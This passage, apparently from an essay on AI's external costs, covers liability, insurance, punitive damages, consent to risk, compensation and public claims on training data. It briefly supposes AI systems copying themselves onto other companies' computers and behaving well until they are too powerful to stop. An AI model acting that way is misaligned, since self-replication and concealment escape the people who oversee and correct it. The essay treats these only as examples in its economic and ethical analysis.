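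Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or the money did little to reduce it. Roughly, spending is worthwhile if

share of avoidable risk removed by a year's GDP × years available × willingness to pay > 1

where willingness to pay is what people would give to remove the avoidable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With a risk of 0.1% it is 0.3, and the country should spend nothing. With a risk of one in a million it is 0.0003, even though the expected cost of such a risk to the world is $80 billion. A large external cost is therefore not enough to justify a safety programme. The programme also has to work at a reasonable price, and a month of extra testing might do so where a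 national research effort would not.

The same test shows why developers underspend on safety. A company that paid for safety itself but bore only one part in 76,000 of the loss would get a result of 3 ÷ 76,000, or about 0.00004, so it would have no financial reason to spend anything. Jones writes that AI companies' actions carry "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

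Growiec and Prettner arrive at much larger sums. Even at γ = 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because the economy in their model grows by 30% a year, so consumption would make up the difference in about seven years. The estimate values safety in a world of explosive growth, and today's governments could not collect anything close to that share of consumption.

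### Damages that no company could pay

Liability is the usual way to make companies take harm to strangers into account. A company that expects to pay for all the damage it causes will buy any precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents. This works only if the company can afford to pay for that damage.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The damage would be $100 trillion, so the expected cost is $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is only $100 million. It will turn down a $200 million precaution that removes the risk, even though the precaution would save outsiders fifty times what it costs.

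A company that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes takes too little care, which the legal economist Steven Shavell named the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Such a company also has too little reason to buy insurance, because much of the loss a policy would cover would otherwise fall on the victims. Frontier developers are among the most valuable companies in the world, so liability can still work well for accidents that cost millions or a few billion dollars, but it fails for the largest ones.

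Insurance does not fill the gap by itself. An insurer can cover a million houses because they do not all burn down in the same year, and the premiums from the many pay for the few. An AI catastrophe could hit every policyholder at once and cost more than all insurers own. Policies typically exclude such risks, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no additional reason to avoid causing human extinction, because no court, claimant or defendant would remain afterward. Any measure meant to make the developer account for this harm must therefore take effect beforehand.

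### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk through punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have led to disaster, the developer would also pay for the risk of that disaster.

For example, suppose a type of system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $10 million. It also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a near miss, such as copying itself onto other companies' computers before engineers shut it down, with $1 million of actual damage. If the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the developer's expected payment for the disaster is

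$10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million

which equals the expected cost. The developer then has the right incentive even though it could never pay for the disaster itself.

The calculation requires two probabilities that nobody knows, and a jury would have to estimate them after a frightening event. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they are 10,000 times as large. A developer that expected such an award would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Some disasters may come without a warning, for instance if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough that nobody can stop it.

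### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

A government could require developers to insure against catastrophe before they release a model. The insurer would have its own money at risk and could inspect the developer, set conditions and charge more for dangerous practices. The developer would pay premiums every year, so it would pay for the risk before any disaster happened.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurance is particularly well suited to catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for faulty products but do little about harm to strangers. However, a badly designed insurance requirement could reduce safety. Insurance makes a company less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes, so safety improves only if the insurer's inspections outweigh that effect. Insurers have sometimes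 charged too little to win customers, or accepted a completed checklist as proof of safety. Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly, and a ban on developers insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

Such an insurer would probably struggle to set its prices, since guesses at the probability that AI causes human extinction differ by a factor of thousands. A premium that is too low gives false reassurance, and if nobody will offer cover, the insurance requirement amounts to a ban. Policies also have limits, so if the limit is $100 billion and the damage is $100 trillion, 99.9% of the loss still falls on the victims.

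American nuclear operators have had such a limit on their liability since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each operator buys a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute to a common fund, regardless of which one caused the accident. The operators' liability is capped at the total of these two layers, roughly $16 billion.

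The common fund gives each operator a reason to care about its rivals' safety. A similar fund for AI could weaken the race in Gan's model a little, because developers would pay for each other's accidents and so might support stricter rules for everyone. But nearly a hundred reactors share the nuclear fund, while only a handful of companies build frontier AI. Reactors also have a long operating record, and even a very bad meltdown would leave most of the country able to pay.

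Critics of the nuclear liability limit see it as a subsidy, because the industry does not pay for the worst accidents it might cause. A similar limit for AI could be a far larger subsidy. At $10 million a life, $16 billion would compensate for 1,600 deaths, while a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths.

### What New York can fine a developer

Safety laws apply before a disaster, and they don't depend on what a company could pay afterwards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million.

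A one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion, which is 80,000 times the $1 million fine. The fine is for a missing document or a late report, not for the risk itself, so a developer that files everything on time can release a model that carries this risk and pay nothing.

The reports could still be more valuable than the fines, because insurers need a record of incidents to set premiums, and courts must learn of near misses before they can charge developers for them. But for a developer at the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual sales. If reporting a near miss could lead to $10 billion in punitive damages, a developer that expected to keep the incident secret would rather risk the fine.

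## Consent, compensation and benefits to outsiders

A fine or an insurance premium can make a developer take account of the people it endangers, but it does not let those people refuse. Suppose a neighbour takes your car for the afternoon without asking, brings it back undamaged and leaves you twice what you would have charged. You come out ahead, but the neighbour has made a decision that was yours to make. Calculations of efficiency leave out this loss of choice. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes expected cost as the standard measure in professional risk analysis, and expected cost is the same whether the person in danger volunteered or never heard of the plan.

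### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström compares releasing a frontier AI model to a risky taxi ride. You are in the back seat with two close relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four of you. You say no. Häggström thinks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had even more reason for restraint than the driver when deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. This was because far more lives were at stake, nobody could say how likely a disaster was, and Altman had asked hardly anyone for permission.

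Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Releasing ever more capable AI exposes everyone to a chance of death that is too large to ignore.
2. Nobody may expose other people to such a chance without their permission.
3. Developers do not have that permission.
4. Developers therefore wrong the people they expose, even if no disaster happens.

The first step depends on a probability that nobody knows. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, accepts that others may disagree, and argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. There are precedents for going ahead without such proof. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but in a report dated 1946 they still called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI released GPT-4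 after judging that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, though it also called for more research in its report on the model.

The first atomic bomb test did not ignite the atmosphere, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 did not end civilisation. Those outcomes do not excuse the decisions to take those risks, just as a safe landing does not excuse a taxi driver who jumps the bridge against the passengers' wishes. Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a "pure" risk imposition. In the case Smith discusses, a bystander could rightly have used force to prevent the act, and a court could rightly punish it. It is harder to say which right the act infringed, since the person endangered was unharmed.

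The second step is too strong unless it sets a limit below which a risk requires no permission, as two objections show. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who drive to work may run somebody over, so anyone who objects to AI because it risks other people's lives is a hypocrite. Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. Nobody did, but cars killed people a few at a time, so governments could respond with speed limits and seat belts, whereas an extinction would leave nobody to make rules.

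### How small a risk needs no permission

Häggström agrees that there must be a limit below which a risk is acceptable. A release with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation would hardly be a concern. To set the limit, Häggström borrows Aaronson's "Faust parameter", which Aaronson first defined as the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson's own figure might be as high as 2%. Häggström applies the same figure to AI development in general.

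Some readers mistook the 2% for an estimate of the danger. Aaronson corrects them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, then separately estimates, by coincidence, a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He thinks AI is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favours going ahead with extreme caution.

A Faust parameter is one person's preference. Aaronson's willingness to jump with a parachute would commit nobody else, because everyone can choose their own level of risk in parachuting, but the risk of extinction is the same for everyone. A parent who would accept no risk at all for the sake of physics is exposed to whatever level the developers choose.

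Whoever sets the figure must also say whether it applies to each release or to AI development as a whole, because a limit of 2% per release soon adds up to far more than 2%. If 2% is the limit for AI development as a whole and developers make 50 releases, each release may carry only about 0.04% on average. Somebody then has to divide the total among developers, because each can truthfully say that its own release adds very little.

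*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis (2016)* considers two ways to defend a right not to be put at risk without bringing daily life to a halt. One is to set a threshold below which a risk infringes no right, and the other is to allow the infringement but require compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems in both and concludes that the right probably cannot survive unless someone can explain where the threshold lies and why.

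### Payment instead of permission

The best-known discussion of compensation is in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of individual rights against the state. Nozick asks why people should not be free to do anything to each other as long as they pay full compensation afterwards.

One objection to letting a company act first and compensate people later is that they can't bargain over the price. Suppose a company would pay up to 100 for permission to do something to you, and you would agree for anything above 30. If the company may act first and pay you 30 later, you are no worse off, but it keeps the entire gain of 70. If it needed your agreement first, you could bargain for part of that gain.

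Another objection is that people fear an injury even when they know they would be compensated for it. If a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month, and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid, even if $2,000 fully makes up for a broken arm. If he then breaks someone else's arm instead, nobody pays you for the fear. Compensation also fails completely if no sum can make up for the injury, as may be true of death.

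Nozick then asks the opposite question, why not forbid everything to which the victims have not agreed. The trouble is that it is sometimes impossible, or absurdly expensive, to find out in advance who the victims will be. A rule that punished every such act would also punish honest accidents. For acts that only might harm someone, this leaves three policies:

- forbid the act, even if it turns out to harm nobody
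- allow it if whoever does it pays the people actually harmed
- allow it if whoever does it pays everyone exposed to the risk.

Nozick suggests that the last of these may be the next best thing when the harm is death, since the dead cannot collect compensation. A person could also sell, while alive, the right to any compensation her estate would receive if she were killed. That could work for plane crashes but not for human extinction, because no company would buy a claim payable only after everyone is dead.

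A developer could conceivably pay everyone in advance for a very small risk. At the American value of a statistical life, a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10 a person, so a developer that imposed this risk on everyone would owe $80 billion per release, about a tenth of what Anthropic has already committed to spend on computing power. At a risk of 1%, it would owe each person $100,000, which no company could pay. Even the $10 payment would not amount to consent, because people who would refuse the risk at that price would still be exposed to it.

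### Before or after the outcome

Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the rules that allow it. People's complaints are compared one at a time and never added up. Killing one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort is therefore wrong, because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs.

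Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses air travel to explain how contractualists disagree about risk. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by a falling piece of aircraft. If contractualists compare complaints before anyone is hurt, air travel is acceptable, because each of these people has only a tiny risk to complain about, while passengers would lose a great deal if flying stopped. But about ten people will be injured, and if contractualists compare complaints afterwards, air travel is wrong, because a farmer who loses an arm has a stronger complaint than anyone who misses a holiday.

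Both views have uncomfortable implications. On the first, the farmer can complain only about having faced a one-in-a-million risk, so he is owed compensation only for that risk. If losing an arm warrants 500,000 in compensation, he gets 50 cents, the same as his uninjured neighbours. Endörfer calls this callous and prefers to judge the complaint after the outcome is known. That view can still permit flights, because passengers can answer the farmer's complaint, at least in part, by compensating him properly.

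Judging after the outcome can be lenient about extinction, though it sounds like the stricter view. Endörfer's version gives full weight only to harms that are almost certain to happen to somebody. A release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone will almost certainly hurt nobody, so this version allows people to discount the harm, even though the expected toll is 8,000 deaths and the aircraft parts injure ten people. This happens because falling parts hit people separately, while extinction hits everyone or no one. A theory that does not add up complaints has no good way to account for that difference. It does better with large risks, since a one-in-ten chance of death would give every person on Earth a strong complaint before anything happened.

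### Driving, geoengineering and AI

Doctors need a patient's informed consent, and the patient can refuse. *Risk Ethics* points out that applying the same rule to everything that puts other people at risk would give every member of society a veto. A single person could then stop a power station. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". So either almost every large project stops, or some people bear risks they have refused.

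Hansson's own solution starts from a presumption that nobody may expose you to risk unless the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed something similar, which Nozick discusses as a kind of trade in which you let other people impose ordinary risks of death on you and may impose them on others in return. Nozick objects that this trade is unfair to a child who dies in traffic before growing old enough to drive.

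Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, may be the closest comparison with AI. A country could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but this might also change rainfall in countries that had no part in the decision.

| Question | Driving | Geoengineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen if everyone had a veto? | Nobody could drive | Nobody could start | Nobody could release a new model |
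| Do the people at risk impose similar risks on others? | Mostly | Only a few countries could | Only a few companies can |
| Can victims get compensation? | Yes, or their families can | Only if they can prove what caused a drought | Yes after a limited accident, no after extinction |
| Does each person at risk stand to gain? | Almost everyone | Depends on where they live | Depends on who shares in the gains |

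Driving comes closest to a fair trade. Even people without a car benefit from it, because their food arrives by lorry. Commuters who endanger pedestrians also walk, and accept the same danger from other drivers. A farmer in Ghana, however, cannot expose OpenAI's staff to anything like the risk that they may be exposing her to. This difference answers much of Decker's charge of hypocrisy.

The case against geoengineering is weaker than it appears in the table, because a hotter planet also endangers people who never agreed to it. The case against AI would be weaker too if AI could prevent deaths on a large scale, because holding it back would then also need a justification.

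### What collective consent would require

Häggström concludes that decisions of this size should require democratic rather than individual consent. That would take elections in which the risks of AI were a central issue and voters knew what they were choosing. *Full speed ahead!* adds that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

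The US elections of November 2026 did not come close to collective consent. AI was a newly prominent issue, but candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few races but that strong AI laws had become much more likely. No ballot let voters choose how much risk of extinction they would accept, and only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. The new Congress could still bring Americans nearer to collective consent by passing a law that sets a limit on risk, since citizens of a democracy generally accept laws they voted against.

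Polls offer no better evidence of consent. Häggström cites surveys from 2023 and 2025 as signs that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. Such a majority would be closer to refusing consent than to giving it, although answers to these questions depend on the wording and many respondents know little about the subject.

Using AI does not imply consent to the risks of the next model, though a developer might point out that more than a billion people have chosen to use it. A subscriber agrees only to terms of service for an existing product, and she would still face the next model's risks if she cancelled.

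Without a vote, a small group of people decides. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and the falling sky* that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they shape the ethics of AI, since they profit from their own investments. They cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third and no African or South American country had produced any. They also think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, so their concerns differ from Häggström's. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) goes further and argues that many people in the industry hold values that the public rejects. It cites researcher Andrew Critch's guess that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. One researcher's guess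 is weak evidence about a whole industry, but a company could lack the public's permission even if it employed nobody with that view.

### Losing to a competitor

The demand for consent is much weaker when the harm is a lost job. John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason in *On Liberty* (1859). Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession, or wins a post that others wanted, gains from the losers' disappointment. Mill held that the losers have no legal or moral right to protection from this kind of suffering unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

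If translators had such a right, they could have vetoed dictionaries on CD-ROM, and workers in every other trade could have vetoed improvements in theirs. A translator also agreed to a contract that allowed her employer to dismiss her. Wanting the job back or needing help does not mean that anyone wronged her.

Mill defended open competition because it serves the general interest, but whether it does depends on facts that AI could change. Fried's trade applies to jobs as well as to traffic. People accept rivals because they are free to compete too, and because someone who loses in one trade can try another. If one kind of system competes in most office occupations at once, a displaced translator has fewer other occupations to try. She also cannot start a rival AI developer, since building a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. She therefore gets less in return for accepting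 the rules as AI competes in more occupations.

A separate difficulty arises if her published translations were in the training data, because she then helped to make the system that replaced her. A young colleague who learned by reading the same translations would have done nothing wrong, and reading is neither fraud nor force. But the colleague could do only one person's work, whereas a developer can sell what its system learned to every agency in the world. Whether that makes the competition unfair depends on what rights she already had in the translations.

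She may have a claim to compensation even if nobody wronged her. Nobody can predict which translators will lose their jobs, but some almost certainly will. On Endörfer's view, that is enough to give those who do a complaint at full strength, like the farmer's, and the people who benefit from automation can meet it by paying. The payment is then a condition of a practice everyone can accept, rather than a penalty for wrongdoing.

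### What outsiders gain

Outsiders also receive most of the benefits of new technology. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Rivals copied the innovations, prices fell, and most of the rest of the value went to customers.

If Nordhaus's figure held for AI, developers would keep about 2% of the value AI creates. They would take most of the profit, as critics complain, but outsiders would get most of the gains. The figure may not apply to AI, because it is an average over half a century of American business and includes many ideas that anyone could copy. A developer with few serious rivals can keep prices, and its own share, much higher. The figure also doesn't show how the other 98% is divided among outsiders, some of whom lose their jobs.

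Some of the gains do not reduce any worker's income. When translation gets cheaper, existing customers gain only what translators lose, but a migrant who could never afford the old price may now get a hospital letter translated for free. If the translation is worth 12 to him, he gains 12 and no translator loses a sale. Cheap legal advice and tutoring could bring similar gains, mostly to people who went without them before.

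Medicine could bring the largest gains, though probably not at once, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) doubts for this reason that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom expects far more from superintelligence itself, and argues that outsiders have a strong interest in getting it soon. The paper considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Suppose superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

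(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

As Bostrom acknowledges, few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, because extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Accounting for this with the degree of caution he takes from health economics research lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. The limit depends much more on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

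Waiting also has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of everyone alive. On a plain count of deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom's fuller models usually favour waiting no more than a few years. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, while researchers study the actual system.

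An average hides serious conflicts between people. If superintelligence adds 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left gains life expectancy from a launch at any risk of death below 67%, while someone with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 25%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to prefer an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable. Whoever chooses the date will therefore overrule some people's preferences.

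Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. This analogy is better than the taxi if the benefits are roughly as large as Bostrom supposes. But a surgeon asks for the patient's consent first, however good the odds, and Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Decker believes people would give it, since everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström guesses that most people would reject the offer even at a 1% risk of death. Neither has asked people, and Decker doesn't specify how much risk they would accept, which is the point in dispute.

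People may also care about more than how long they themselves live. Many want their grandchildren to have grandchildren, but Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes its perspective as only one component of a fuller view.

### Gains that could compensate and gains that do

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. They don't have to actually pay the compensation, so replacing a worker passes if the firm gains 40,000 a year and she loses 15,000.

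The usual defence, that gains and losses even out over a lifetime, is more plausible for small losses than for large ones. The translator loses from this change but gains from cheaper phones, food and medicine, each of which put somebody else out of work. If a typical innovation saves her 500 a year, she needs 30 of them to make up for losing 15,000 a year, and some of the 30 may threaten her next job.

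Compensating the losers requires someone who can collect from the winners. A government can tax firms and customers at home but has much less power over winners abroad. When a bank in Ohio replaces workers in Manila with AI, the people who need support are in the Philippines, while most of the profits are in the United States. Worldwide, the winners could compensate the losers, but there is no world government to make them do so.

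Money can compensate for most of what people lose when they lose a job. If the translator receives 15,000 a year, she has as much to live on as before, though she may still miss the work. On Mill's view, nobody needed her permission in the first place.

Death is harder to compensate than other losses. Almost nobody would sell their life for $10 million, the value economists put on one. After an ordinary accident, a court can at least order payment to the victim's family. After an extinction, no family would be left to receive it, so the winners could not compensate the losers even in principle. Miners and divers do accept a risk of death in return for higher pay, but they agree to it beforehand and can refuse the job.

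## Whether external costs justify a claim on training data

Outsiders can be compensated for lost jobs or for living with a risk of catastrophe only if somebody has the power to collect the money. Chan and colleagues propose that a public trust collect it by licensing training data to developers for a royalty. They argue that harm to outsiders justifies public control of training data, and that inference is the hardest part of their argument to defend.

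### Five premises

Chan and colleagues outline their case in five steps, which come to this:

1. AI development depends heavily on the digital commons.
2. Private companies control that development, and the people who supply the data have almost no say in it.
3. Outsiders bear costs of AI that the companies do not pay.
4. No existing remedy corrects this.
5. Public control of training data would help to correct it.

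Developers depend on the commons as a whole but hardly at all on any one person's part of it. A novelist who withdraws her books gains no bargaining power, because a few documents make no noticeable difference to the finished model. Developers also have other sources of data. Google holds its users' emails and searches, and many companies pay people to write examples or rate a model's answers. Artificial data is a growing substitute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that by 2023 researchers had already made a model both more helpful and less harmful by using feedback from another model.

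AI is also privately controlled, but that is a complaint about power rather than cost, and it would stand even if AI harmed nobody. Chan and colleagues take democratic control to mean deciding together how AI is built and used. Giving everyone free access to the models would not achieve that, and might make it harder for a society to restrict uses it does not want.

The premise about costs is partly true. Job loss is an external cost when a missing market makes it wasteful, and catastrophic risk is an external cost even when its probability is very low. Chan and colleagues add damage to the commons. People who get answers from a chatbot stop visiting the websites those answers came from, so the sites lose advertising income, while cheap machine-written text makes good contributions harder to find. This harm is the most closely tied to data because it damages the resource that developers draw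 on. Yet even this harm comes mostly from people using the model, since a chatbot trained on entirely different data would take as many visitors from Stack Exchange if its answers were as good.

The weakest premise is that no existing remedy works. Few laws made developers pay for these costs in 2023, but that does not show a tax or liability rule would fail. Faivre and Cen point out that governments already have tax auditors, and that the US Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while other bills need more votes.

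Private markets for data are another candidate. In *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built that runs computations where the data is stored. Contributors keep their files, set conditions and can charge for access. In one trial, outside researchers audited more than 80 million data points from LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion without seeing the raw records. A hospital could use such a market to charge for access to its archives. The market would do little for people whose writing is already on the open web, where developers can copy it, and nothing for a call-centre worker who has no data to sell.

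### Smoke and cotton

If smoke from a cotton mill dirties its neighbours' washing, they have a claim for the damage and perhaps a right to make the mill stop, but no claim on its cotton.

A charge on training data would also be a poor way to reduce harms from AI, because it breaks what economists call the targeting principle, that a charge meant to reduce a harm should fall on the harm itself. A charge on cotton would break the same principle if the aim were cleaner air. A water-powered cotton mill that gives off no smoke would pay in full, while a coal-fired wool mill would pay nothing. Similarly, two developers might train on the same text, and one might sell its system to a weather service and the other to a call centre. Both would owe the same for the data, though only the call centre dismisses anyone.

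Taxing an input can also waste resources. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), Diamond and Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should not distort how firms produce, even if its other taxes distort what people buy. If firms could make more from the same resources, the government could have them do so and pass the extra output on to consumers by lowering a tax. The theorem counts against taxing firms' machines, and according to *Optimal Inefficient Production*, it is the basis for the rule against taxing intermediate goods, which firms use to make other things.

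For example, a developer can build a model from existing text at a cost of 100, but a public body then starts charging 20 for the text. The developer generates its own text instead, because the extra computing power brings the total to only 115, compared with 120 if it paid the charge. Society has spent 15 more on the same model, the public body collects nothing, and just as many translators lose their jobs.

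Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem assumes competitive firms that earn no pure profit, which hardly describes frontier AI. With weaker competition, a tax on an intermediate good can sometimes raise welfare. The theorem is also about raising revenue. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) applies it to AI but sets aside taxes meant to correct external costs. The theorem therefore counts against taxing an input, such as a mill's cotton, for revenue, but not against taxing an external cost, such as the mill's smoke.

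Korinek and Lockwood give a reason to tax data rather than other inputs. A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, and they suggest that the same may be true of datasets that nobody can replicate. For example, a charge on text written before 2020 cannot reduce how much of it exists. But they warn against heavily taxing things that only look fixed, and the overall supply of text can change because people keep writing and developers can generate substitutes. If the aim is to capture the exceptional profits that developers earn from free text, a government can also tax those profits directly, without anyone having to establish a claim on the data.

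### When nobody can measure the smoke

If inspectors cannot measure smoke, or cannot tell which chimney dirtied which washing line, they can still weigh the coal each mill burns. A tax on coal is cruder than a tax on smoke, since a mill that fits a filter still pays the same tax, but a coal tax may be the best charge available.

The argument for a charge on data is that AI's harms are hard to trace. Nobody can say how much one illustrator's drawings contributed to an image generator, or how many commissions she lost because of it. Faivre and Cen think a government could instead tax something it can count, such as the number of non-synthetic training examples. In their view, a corrective tax should fall on the harmful activity or its closest measurable substitute, and on something the taxpayer can still reduce. They accept that taxing a poor substitute will overcharge some firms and undercharge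 others.

The amount of training data is a poor proxy for job loss because the two don't rise together the way coal burned and smoke do. After a developer trains a model, ten people or ten million could lose work to it without any change in the data. A system trained on half as much text could displace more people if it were better at office work.

The royalty that Chan and colleagues propose avoids part of this problem because it is a share of revenue, which grows as AI takes over more paid work. But the royalty then measures harm by revenue and uses the data only to determine who has to pay. A government could tax the same revenue without controlling any data. Revenue is also a rough measure of harm, since it includes sales to firms that keep all their staff.

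Job loss may also be easier to measure than the defence assumes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that a tax authority, unlike rival firms, can demand payroll records and audit what firms buy. Those records would measure job loss more directly than a count of training examples does, though they would not show whether AI caused a particular dismissal.

### Four grounds for a claim on data

If a mill took its neighbours' cotton without paying, they would have a claim on the cotton whether or not the mill's smoke harmed them. Arguments for a public claim on training data often confuse these two grounds, unpaid use and external harm. One way to separate them is to consider a developer that trains only on synthetic data, or on data it has paid for in full, but whose system displaces as many workers as any other.

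| Ground | What outsiders would be owed | Does it apply to this developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Compensation for their losses | Yes, but as a claim for damage |
| Contribution made | Payment for what they supplied | No, unless the synthetic data derives from their work |
| Shared ownership of the commons | A fee for using common property | No, with the same exception |
| Bargaining power | Whatever the public can negotiate | No, because the developer does not need the public's data |

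Chan and colleagues concede that unemployment "exists even when training datasets are collected through crowdworkers", who are paid to produce data piece by piece. They mention programmers whom companies hire to write code as training data for models that may replace programmers. Suppose a developer pays 1,000 programmers well for this work, and 100,000 others then lose their jobs. The 1,000 agreed to the deal, but nobody asked the 100,000, and better pay for data would not help them. Chan and colleagues respond by bringing crowdworkers' data under the trust as well. This extends the trust's power, but its claim to that data does not rest on the digital commons.

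Someone whose work helped to build a profitable product has a reason to ask for a share, whether or not the product harms her. But a share based on contribution does not depend on how much she has lost. A translator who has published twenty novels of 75,000 words each has supplied about 2 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. If the company had to pay $10 billion into a fund that divided the money equally by token, the translator would receive about $1,300. A retired historian who had written twice as much would receive about $2,700 despite having lost nothing, and a call-centre worker who has published nothing would receive nothing, even if she lost her job to AI.

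Any other division is open to dispute. Removing the translator's novels would leave the model almost unchanged, so by that measure her contribution is worth almost nothing. The same is true of nearly every other author, but if all their work were removed, there would be no model.

Synthetic data complicates the test because the model that generated it usually learned from human writing. The translator could argue that a developer using such data is still using her work indirectly. She could therefore still have a claim in principle, but it becomes harder to trace with each generation of models.

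**Shared ownership.** If the commons belongs to everyone, everyone could charge for its use, including people who wrote none of it, though it is less clear who counts as "everyone". Chan and colleagues describe the commons as the work of humanity, citing the *Analects* of Confucius and the *Federalist Papers*, both free on Project Gutenberg, but their trust would be national. An American trust would collect money for Chinese philosophy and Kenyan news reports, and call-centre workers in Manila would have no share unless Americans chose to give them one.

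Training on the commons also does not use it up. Wikipedia is still available to other readers afterward. An owner may charge even for harmless use, as a farmer may charge people to cross an empty field, but search engines and textbook publishers have used the same commons for years without paying the public. Anyone who defends a royalty on AI companies alone has to explain why they should be treated differently. The best explanation is probably that AI competes with the people who wrote the material, which again bases the claim on harm.

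Outsiders could claim training data because they need bargaining power over developers, who want the data. This argument does not require them to show that anyone owes them the data. It fits Chan and colleagues' concern about the imbalance of power, but the bargaining power is likely to weaken when outsiders need it most. Better models generate better data, so developers may need the public's data less as their systems become able to displace more people. Chan and colleagues conclude that a trust should start early.

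The public's leverage over developers may also come from the law rather than from the data. Chan and colleagues think a complete ban on copying from the web is infeasible, so they suggest a law requiring commercial developers to get the trust's permission to train on material copied from the web. A legislature strong enough to pass that law could probably pass a tax. Voters may still find it easier to support payment for something companies took than a new tax. But control of electricity or chips would also give the public leverage over developers.

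The case is strongest for people who both supplied the data and lost work to the resulting system, such as illustrators. In March 2023, OpenAI was selling 115 rounds of image generation for $15, and none of that money went to the artists whose pictures had made the system possible. An illustrator in that position has one claim for her pictures and another for her lost income, and a fair licence fee would settle only the first.

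### What a 10% royalty would change

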